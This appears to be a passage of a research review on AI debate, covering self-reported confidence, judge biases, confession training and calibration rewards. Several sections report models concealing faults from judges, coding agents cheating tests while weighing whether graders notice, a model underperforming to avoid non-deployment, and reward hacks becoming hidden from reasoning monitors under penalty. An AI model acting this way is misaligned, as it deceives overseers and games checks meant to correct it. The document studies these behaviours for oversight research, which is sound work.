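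GPT-5 mini then rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions. Token-level confidence separated flawed responses from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. It also correlated more strongly with the quality ratings for the Constructor (0.335 on average) than for the Auditor (0.177).

The researchers suggest that a supporting argument is more predictable, while a critic can choose among many possible objections. So an Auditor's words may have low probabilities even if its criticism is sound.

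Both AUROC figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the token probabilities and reported the best. They also tested one type of task, with one model as the rater, and measured the quality of the reasoning instead of whether the final score was right. Even so, the result is a good reason not to compare a critic's token-level confidence directly with that of the debater it criticises.

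### Rules for using the numbers

A debate system should record each debater's answer and confidence before showing it anyone else's. In 11 of 14 settings in ConfMAD's debates over exam questions, the more confident model was right less often in the disagreements that remained after one round than in the initial ones, partly because the easier disagreements had already been settled. Later confidence figures are still worth keeping, since Ji's debaters' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the second round. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a method that combines both debaters' confidence from before and after an exchange into a single figure.

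Confidence is best recalibrated separately for each model, and for each role if the debaters have different roles. On hard arithmetic, the ECE of raw stated confidence was 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 for Phi-4, so no single correction would have suited both. If a model gives nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers, the other debaters are better off not seeing its figures. The system in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) estimates a debater's reliability from how often it was right in similar past debates, rather than from self-reports, and labels its answer "high confidence" if the estimate is above 0.55.

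A rise in confidence that follows agreement is not a reliable sign that the answer is correct. If model A in the earlier example adopts the answer of B and C and reports 90%, the group has three matching reports but no more evidence than before. The tester should check the first-round answers to see whether A changed its mind because of a new fact or calculation, as GPT-4o-mini did when it learned where maize came from. If A cites only the others' agreement or confidence, its new 90% should not count as a third vote.

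## Giving self-reports to the judge

In a competitive debate, a debater's self-report is most useful to the judge, who is also the person the debater has most reason to mislead. Whoever runs the debate therefore has to decide whether and when to show the judge the report. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether seeing self-reports makes judges' verdicts more accurate, so most of the evidence below comes from experiments on how judges react to arguments, criticism and expressions of doubt.

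### Three ways to use the report

The simplest arrangement is to put the self-audit and confidence figure in the transcript. In the averaging example, the judge reads the debater's argument, then its admission that an empty list crashes the function, then its estimate that the claim is 30% likely to be true. The opponent can also use the admission.

In the second arrangement, the judge first reaches a verdict on the arguments alone, then reads the self-report and may revise its verdict. Comparing the two verdicts shows how many changed from wrong to right after the judge read the report, and how many from right to wrong.

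In the third, the judge never sees the report. It goes to an overseer, the person or system that decides what to do with the verdict. The overseer might run the function on an empty list before accepting a win for the debater. This removes the debater's reason to hide the fault, unless the overseer's response affects the debater's reward, in which case the debater has a reason to persuade the overseer as well as the judge.

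Having the judge give a first verdict before it reads a debater's self-report protects it from relying too heavily on the report. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of model judges that can use tools, a judge checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but a false note from a supposed expert, shown beforehand, still lowered its score for the work from 0.99 to 0.70. A debater's confidence figure could have a similar effect on a judge that reads it before checking the claim.

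The drawback is that people who have committed to a verdict may resist changing it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. Among judges who started out wrong, 61.5% of those with low confidence switched to the right answer, but only 33.3% of those with high confidence did. Carro and colleagues also found that debate gave more help to human judges who were less sure at the start. A report shown after a confident first verdict may therefore come too late to change it. Model judges don't have this problem, because a tester can run one copy with the report and another without it.

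### When an admission costs the verdict

Suppose a debater knows of a serious fault in its claim, and its chances of winning are as follows.

| | Opponent says nothing about the fault | Opponent exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Debater admits the fault | 45% | 45% |
| Debater hides the fault | 70% | 25% |

If the opponent stays silent, admitting the fault costs the debater 25 points. If the opponent would have exposed it, admitting it first gains 20 points. Let e be the probability that the opponent exposes a hidden fault. Hiding it gives a chance of winning of

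0.70 × (1 − e) + 0.25 × e = 0.70 − 0.45e

which is below 45% only when e is above 0.56. In consultancy there is no opponent, so e is zero and hiding the fault always pays.

The calculation also depends on the judge penalizing a fault more when the opponent exposes it than when the debater admits it. If the judge gave the debater a 25% chance in both cases, admitting the fault would never help the debater, however good the opponent was.

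The judge could instead become suspicious of claims that come without an admission. If that lowered the 70% in the table to 40%, the debater would do better to admit the fault whatever its opponent did. Economists have studied this kind of pressure in models where a sender, such as a seller, can reveal evidence to a receiver, such as a buyer. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains the classic result, which Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, that the sender reveals everything.

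To apply the argument to debaters, suppose each claim has no fault, a minor fault or a fatal one, and every debater can prove which. Debaters with faultless claims prove it. The judge then knows that any silent debater's claim has a fault, so debaters whose faults are minor do better by proving it. Only debaters with fatal faults then stay silent, so the judge can infer a fatal fault from silence.

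Debaters can't prove that their claims have no faults. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), full disclosure typically fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. A debater can show that its function crashes on an empty list, but not that it looked for other faults and found none.

This limits how suspicious of silence a reasonable judge can be. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false, and the debater has noticed the fatal fault in 12 of them. Even if the debater hides all 12, a claim without an admission has only a 30% chance of being false, while a claim with an admitted fatal fault is certainly false. A judge who cares about the truth can't treat silence as worse than that admission, so suspicion alone will never make admitting a fatal fault the better choice for the debater.

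Suspicion may instead encourage debaters to admit harmless faults. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a 2011 model by Dziuda in which a calculating sender reveals some unfavourable evidence so that the receiver thinks it is honest. A debater could do the same by admitting that its function is slow on very long lists.

### Rules that make admissions cheaper

Irving and colleagues suggested a rule that would change these payoffs. When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters would state their confidence in each point, and the opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence. Giving a shaky point 55% rather than 95% would therefore offer a debater some protection. They added that this would need experiments, since people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

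They also wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation example, a debater might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and its opponent could try to show that one is clearly better. The rule needs a balance, because debate would be useless if debaters could always win by saying that nobody can know.

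Another approach is to ask a debater to admit a fault after the opponent has named it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate rules that they developed at OpenAI in 2019 with people as debaters. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each one. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, and a challenged one may become the subject of the next round. If the debaters concede every objection, the judge should assume that most of the objections would have held up and that there were no other obvious ones. Conceding does the debater little further harm, because the opponent has already named the fault, and it saves the debater from risking the whole debate on a point it would lose. But this rule can't reveal a fault that the opponent has missed.

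### How judges react to doubt

The payoff table assumes that an admission lowers the debater's chances, and studies of model judges support this. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), all the models tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. The judges were grading answers to questions, with no opposing debater.

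*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same preference when models graded job interview answers. Confident answers scored 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models kept their original bias or became more biased.

The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made the wording of one of two competing answers more assertive, verdicts moved towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, 8 to 14 with a second method, and at most 2 with a third. The researchers suggest that judges scoring qualities such as fluency and authority give too much credit for an assertive tone. A tester could run the same check on a debate judge by randomly adding "I am 60% sure" to some arguments and "I am 95% sure" to others. These figures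 carry no information, so they should not change the verdicts.

Style also influences human judges, even when an opponent can reply. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates between models about who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use jargon, contain fallacies or exploit the influence of early information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which of the four changes worked. It also used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary variation in style probably matters less.

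A self-audit makes a debater's case longer and often more technical, so it could win votes for reasons unrelated to its content. Requiring both sides' audits to have the same fixed length and format would reduce this risk.

### When both debaters are wrong

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. They reasoned that verdicts in debates between two liars don't change which strategy is best, and so don't affect what training should reward. But someone using a debate to check an answer needs to know when both answers are wrong.

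In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which this happened often enough to measure. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming problem and defended it before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano. The debaters could choose their positions, and the judge could accept both solutions or reject both. In the consultancy version, two consultants defended their solutions without responding to each other.

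When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Across all the programming problems, it accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the code, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Consultancy changed 4.6%.

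Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. The format may have contributed. In a later post, the researchers said they had abandoned debates between two solutions because debaters judged only on their own answers have no incentive to engage with each other.

A self-audit could matter most when both debaters are wrong. A debater that is right usually has a reason to show what is wrong with the other's answer and knows enough to do it. When both are wrong, neither may know the right answer, and if they have made the same mistake, neither can expose it without damaging its own case. The judge then has to learn about the mistake from the debaters' admissions, an outside critic or its own checks.

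When two copies of a model are both wrong, they have often overlooked the same fault, so the audit has to find it before either debater can disclose it. The judge must also be free to reject both answers. If one side has to win, the judge must choose a wrong answer even when both debaters honestly admit their errors, and only an overseer could act on those admissions.

The audit also has to improve on a simpler remedy, which is to show the judge the answers without any arguments. Across the study's programming problems and visual puzzles, the judge did as well or better this way in nearly every condition, so an audit that only undid the damage from the debate would be no better than leaving the debate out.

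### A critic instead of a self-audit

The same researchers had more success with a single answer and a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a second copy of it decides whether it agrees. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy on competitive programming and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of debater and judge models.

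They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In a sample of correct verdicts from one failed pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

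The critic's first message provided almost all the benefit. In the three successful pairs, leaving out the rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts. More argument from the proposer's side didn't help either. Adding a second consultant to the programming task made no significant difference for one pair and made the judge worse for another.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and a less favorable explanation of the gains. For three pairs, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.47 to 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because the critic is more likely to be wrong on hard questions. But the researchers suspect the judge is often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they told it to check for itself.

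A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because judges accept nearly everything in consultancy. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate ahead by about 11 points on the logic puzzles. For the stronger Qwen pair, it was ahead by 7.6 points on programming and 2.5 on mathematics. Debate therefore keeps its advantage, though on some tasks the gain is smaller than the macro-F1 scores suggest.

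A self-audit could take the place of the critic's message, but it differs in several ways.

| | Self-audit | Independent critique |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One more reply in a conversation that already contains the problem | A new conversation in which the critic has to work through the problem |
| Knowledge | The debater may remember guesses and shortcuts that its answer doesn't show | The critic sees only the finished answer, but isn't biased towards it as its own |
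| Incentive in a competitive debate | The debater loses by naming a serious fault | The critic wins by persuading the judge of any fault, real or not |

Because of these incentives, debaters admit too few faults and critics allege too many. Suppose again that 30 of 100 claims are false. A debater admits a serious fault in 20% of its false claims and, mistakenly, in 2% of its true ones. A critic alleges a serious fault in 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones.

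| | False claims it flags | Chance the claim is false if flagged | Chance the claim is false if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6 of 30 | 81% | 26% |
| Critic | 24 of 30 | 63% | 10% |

A debater's admission that a claim is false is stronger evidence than a critic's accusation, because the debater had a reason not to make it. But the critic finds four times as many false claims, and the absence of an accusation is much better evidence that a claim is true than the absence of an admission. A judge who can have only one of these reports should usually choose the critic's.

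The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had an easier task than a real opponent, because it could agree with the solution and the researchers weren't training it to win. Competitive critics can exploit a judge. In Google DeepMind's training experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues initially didn't limit the length of critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain complicated faults.

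The same experiment suggests that a prompt asking for candour may stop working during training. When the researchers gave models prompts that encouraged misaligned behaviour, training them to win the judge's votes still made their answers more accurate. If rewards can override those prompts, they can probably also override a prompt to admit faults, unless the debater is rewarded separately for its report.

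If the budget allows, the overseer can use both methods. The debater writes its self-audit privately, an independent critic reviews the claim without seeing the audit, and the overseer compares the audit with the critique. If the debater and the critic both point to the empty list, the overseer should test that case first.

### Arguing for what the debater believes

A judge who sees no self-report might still hope to notice when a debater doesn't believe its own case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a debater's belief in its case makes a difference. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions where rewording didn't change any model's view. The models then debated both sides before Claude 3.5 Haiku.

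All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' beliefs, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Models also tended to cite more evidence and attack their opponents more when defending a view they didn't hold. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models.

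A simpler explanation for the advantage is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. The side they believed in would then win more often even if they argued both sides equally well. The judge's own opinions seem to have mattered a great deal, since it chose the same side of a question in about 78% to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was debating. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would lead a judge towards the truth.

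Even if believing a claim makes a debater more persuasive, this helps the judge only when a debater is hiding a flaw it knows about. A debater that has overlooked the empty list believes its claim, so it gets the full persuasive advantage of belief even though it is wrong.

The study also found that models often chose to defend the judge's side over their own when they were told that the judge held opposing views. They rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. If a debater is free to choose its claim and its self-report is supposed to be sincere, it should therefore not receive a description of the judge.

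### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have required debaters to disclose a fault or a confidence figure and then measured whether the judge became more accurate. Prasad and Nguyen collected debaters' confidence, but their policy motions had no right answers. Elasky and colleagues measured judges' accuracy, but the criticism came from a second model.

An experiment could fill the gap by using questions with known answers, such as programming problems with hidden tests. Two debaters would each choose their own answer, and the judge could accept either, both or neither. The tester would compare several versions of each debate.

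| Version | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Answers only | The two answers without arguments |
| Ordinary debate | Answers and arguments |
| Restatement | The debate, plus a restatement of each claim as long as a self-audit |
| Open report | The debate, plus each debater's self-audit and confidence |
| Delayed report | The debate, then the reports after a first verdict |
| Mismatched report | The debate, plus reports the same model wrote about other answers to the same problem |
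| Critique | The debate, plus an independent criticism of each answer, as long as a self-audit |

The mismatched reports test whether the content matters. If they help the judge as much as the genuine ones, the judge is probably just becoming more sceptical whenever it reads about a fault. For the overseer arrangement, the tester would keep the verdicts from the ordinary debates and apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting any winning claim in which the debater's stated confidence was below 50%. The rule should be chosen using a separate set of questions.

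The tester should report results separately for debates in which both answers are right, one is right and neither is right. The last group determines how large the experiment must be. If each version used different debates, the tester would need about 120 debates from this group per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the judge's accuracy from 11% to 25%. If both debaters are wrong on a tenth of the problems, getting 120 such debates would take about 1,200 problems. Running every version on the same debates would usually require fewer.

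The experiment should also vary who reads the debaters' reports. In half the debates, the tester tells the debaters that the judge will read them. In the other half, the tester tells them that only the overseer and a second judge, whose verdict doesn't count towards winning, will do so. If the second judge benefits from the private reports but the first doesn't benefit from the open ones, the debaters are probably holding back when the verdict counts. If neither judge benefits, the tester should check whether the private reports name the real faults. If they do, the judges are failing to use them. If they don't, the debaters are either missing the faults or hiding them even from the overseer.

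## Rewarding the report separately from the answer

A model can be prompted to report honestly, but it may have learned in training that admitting a fault lowers its reward. This matters because models notice many of the failures they don't report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated when a test conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

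Giving the model a dedicated place to report a problem may not be enough. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an agent's work in which a tool had accepted a query but never returned the results that the user's question depended on. The model answered the question and then, in the same reply, filled in a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. The gap appeared in the record in 30 cases, and in all 30 the answer had already mentioned it. In the other 70, it appeared in neither. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for every log.

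If prompting fails, a developer can train the model to report honestly. Anthropic's honesty training, for instance, used examples of honest replies. The developer can also reward the report itself, in a way that never penalizes the model for an admission.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method of this kind. A confession is a separate report that the model writes after its answer, when a system message requests it. It has three parts:

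1. a list of all the instructions, constraints and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each one
3. a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these confessions. The reward for the answer covered the usual mix of correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate grading model scored the confession only on whether it listed all the objectives, judged compliance accurately and covered the uncertainties. That score applied only to the confession, so an admission could not change the reward for the answer.

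A model that cheats therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a second reward for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the offender can turn itself in. Any penalty for the admitted offence would also penalise the admission. The separation also protects the answer, because a model might learn to cheat in ways that are easy to confess if the confession's reward counted towards the answer.

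The same weights still produce both the report and the answer, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer.

Confession training does not need an answer key, because the grader assesses the evidence in the report. In the averaging example, the debater would state the requirement that the function work for any list, say that the function fails it, and point to the division by zero. A grader that would have overlooked the empty list can still confirm the fault once the debater points it out.

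### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke it to cheat, disobey instructions, invent facts or scheme. The model worked alone, with no opponent or debate judge. Averaged over the tests, it failed to comply and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all answers, including the ones where the model had nothing to confess. The share of failures that go unconfessed is larger:

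P(no confession | failure) = P(failure and no confession) / P(failure)

If the model fails on half of the tasks, 4.4% of all answers is 8.8% of failures, but if it fails on only a tenth of them, the same 4.4% is 44% of failures. A judge who already suspects a failure needs the percentage of failures, which can't be worked out for each test from one average across tests with different failure rates.

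Barak and colleagues tested the effect of a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Another model sorted the confessions into five categories, ranging from reporting the bad behaviour as a failed objective to denying that it had happened. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even the untrained model usually reported good behaviour or raised no problem. After bad behaviour, the trained model was much more likely to report a failed objective, whereas the untrained model often reported only uncertainty.

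Results on one test appeared to get worse. In that test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, so it had a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model admitted in many confessions to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit. The graders counted most of these borderline cases as misses. Such a confession would be enough for a judge deciding whether an answer is right, but a developer would not learn from it why the model had answered wrongly.

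### Why admitting can be easier than lying

If a model can fool a grader about its answer, it can presumably fool the grader about its confession too. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that honesty can still be the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Training on the answer then favours the trick. The confession offers a different choice. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission, and b the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

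a > b

If a false denial succeeds half the time, the model does better by admitting the trick as long as the grader accepts the admission more than half the time. A false denial needs a story that fits all the evidence, while a true admission should easily convince the grader because the model can show exactly how it beat the tests. Checking one named trick also takes much less work than searching a whole solution for faults.

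Whether the inequality holds is an empirical question, and it could reverse. A model far more capable than its grader might invent convincing evidence of compliance, which would raise b. A grader that distrusts unusual admissions would lower a. The argument is strongest for deliberate and obvious cheating, where there is plenty of evidence, and weaker for a debater that slants an argument by leaving something out.

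### Training against an exploitable grader

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak grader to score both the answer and the confession during training. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right, and the grader often accepted the labels as correct.

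As training went on, the answers scored better with the weak grader and worse with a stronger evaluator. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all of its failures to comply. In its confession for the chef's letter, it said it had tried to alternate the counts and had labelled the sentences, but had not met the requirement.

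This is good evidence that a flawed grader can reward honest reports while it rewards dishonest answers. But it comes from one kind of task, which suits the method because the false labels are visible in the text. A grader that can't reliably count every sentence can still check a single sentence identified in the confession. An argument that rests on a misleading summary of a long document would be harder to check this way.

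### Errors the model has not noticed

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. No reward can make a model report a mistake it doesn't know about, so confessions mainly help with failures the model is concealing. Training might teach the model to check its work more carefully before confessing, but that check would be a self-audit and have the same limits.

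The fixed structure has a similar weakness. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer its questions honestly and never raise a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's reasoning, which it writes for its own use, can reveal such a problem by accident. When the researchers gave a monitoring model the confession, the reasoning or both, the confession was often less useful than the reasoning, though it helped in some cases. Many of those tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, and being influenced is not clearly wrongdoing that a model should confess. Confessions, however, still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

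### What happens when disclosure is penalised

Google reported a case in which training created the opposite incentive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

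Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

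If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who measured honesty by counting open mentions would have seen a large improvement. Nearly two-thirds of the final hacks were still visible in the reasoning, but the penalty was moving the model toward hiding them.

A debater that loses votes for each fault it admits faces the same incentive, although the reasoning in this run was not a report to anyone and the setting was not a debate. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

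A model taught to disclose what influences its answers can keep doing so after it learns to exploit its reward. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. They then trained it on tasks where hints of a new kind pointed to wrong answers that would earn a high reward. After this second stage, 6% of its responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the first stage. The second stage rewarded following the hints but did not reward hiding them, and by the end the model acknowledged their influence 94% of the time.

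### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a debater's stated confidence. Reasoning models are usually trained with 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. As MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains, a lucky guess then earns as much as a careful solution, and expressing doubt earns nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

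y − (q − y)²

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

As with the quadratic reward for debaters' bets, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The type of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, has no upper limit on its penalties. If it replaced the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more than an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

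Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on those questions and on six other sets, including ones on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
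|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate model rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores as a model that reports full confidence in every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. More importantly for a judge, it raised the AUROC to 0.69. Recalibration alone could have produced the low ECE, but it could not have improved how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

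The benefit only partly carried over to other subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. In a second experiment, with training on mathematics, the reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to rate the answers was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

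In the study, prompting alone improved calibration only slightly. The researchers told the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, in the same words they used for the model trained with the calibration reward, and its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Unlike confession training, this method needs to know which answers are right. A developer who used the debate judge's verdicts instead would be training the debater to predict whether it will win. The judge should also not see the number during training. Suppose the debater earns 1 point for winning plus the Brier penalty, and its chance of winning rises steadily with its stated confidence, by b in total between 0% and 100%. Its average reward, leaving out terms that q does not affect, is

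b × q − (q − p)²

which is largest at q = p + b/2. If sounding certain wins 30 points more of the verdicts than admitting total doubt, a debater with a 60% chance of being right should report 75%. Hiding the number from the judge makes b zero and restores the honest report. In cooperative debate, where Zhu and colleagues trained models to state confidence accurately, a debater has no verdict to win by exaggerating.

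### Paying one debater for its probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, one debater's whole job is to give accurate probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed it to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

Their example uses the fact that a computer can quickly tell that a large number has factors without being able to find any. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which. If the debate rules require him to attack only one, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

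In the new format, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A round works as follows.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims that together should settle it.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice is rewarded if she correctly predicted the direction in which these probabilities disagree with Bob's earlier estimate for the whole claim. Bob loses what she gains.
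4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about that claim.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. When Bob has put a claim at 90% and Alice says this is too high, she gains 0.9 if the claim is false and loses 0.1 if it is true.

Bob can now defeat Alice's argument by stating his uncertainty honestly, without finding which of the ten claims is false. He gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. Alice can pick any range and say that 90% is too low, but she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero.

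But Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, so the guarantee for an honest prover requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of its parts can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10, and errors of 5 points in each can add up to 50 points. If it requires only that a majority of studies support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4 and the same errors add up to at most 20 points. The format works poorly for long chains of precise reasoning, such as mathematical proofs.

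Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument whose parts it can answer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the debate. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the average reward for a wrong answer below that amount, even if the argument is unstable. An unstable argument may therefore cause a true answer to be rejected, but it does not cause false answers to be rewarded on average. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

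The guaranteed reward can be very small. With ρ at 4 and a depth of three, it is 1/256, while a single last-round estimate can lose either side up to a full point. Detecting such a small difference during training would take many debates. A training method also may not find the strategies that the theorem identifies as best for the two debaters.

### A trial with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in this format, using debates about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Both debaters began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for human judgement. They updated the estimator with a Brier penalty after every batch of debates, and the prover after every fifth batch.

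Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its reward was about zero or less. In the sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage.

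Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural. The theory assumes well-calibrated estimates, sensible decompositions and reliable final judgements, and in their runs the failure of each assumption made the other failures worse. Badly chosen claims were hard to judge, which made the labels noisy. The estimator therefore learned little, and the prover had no consistent errors to exploit.

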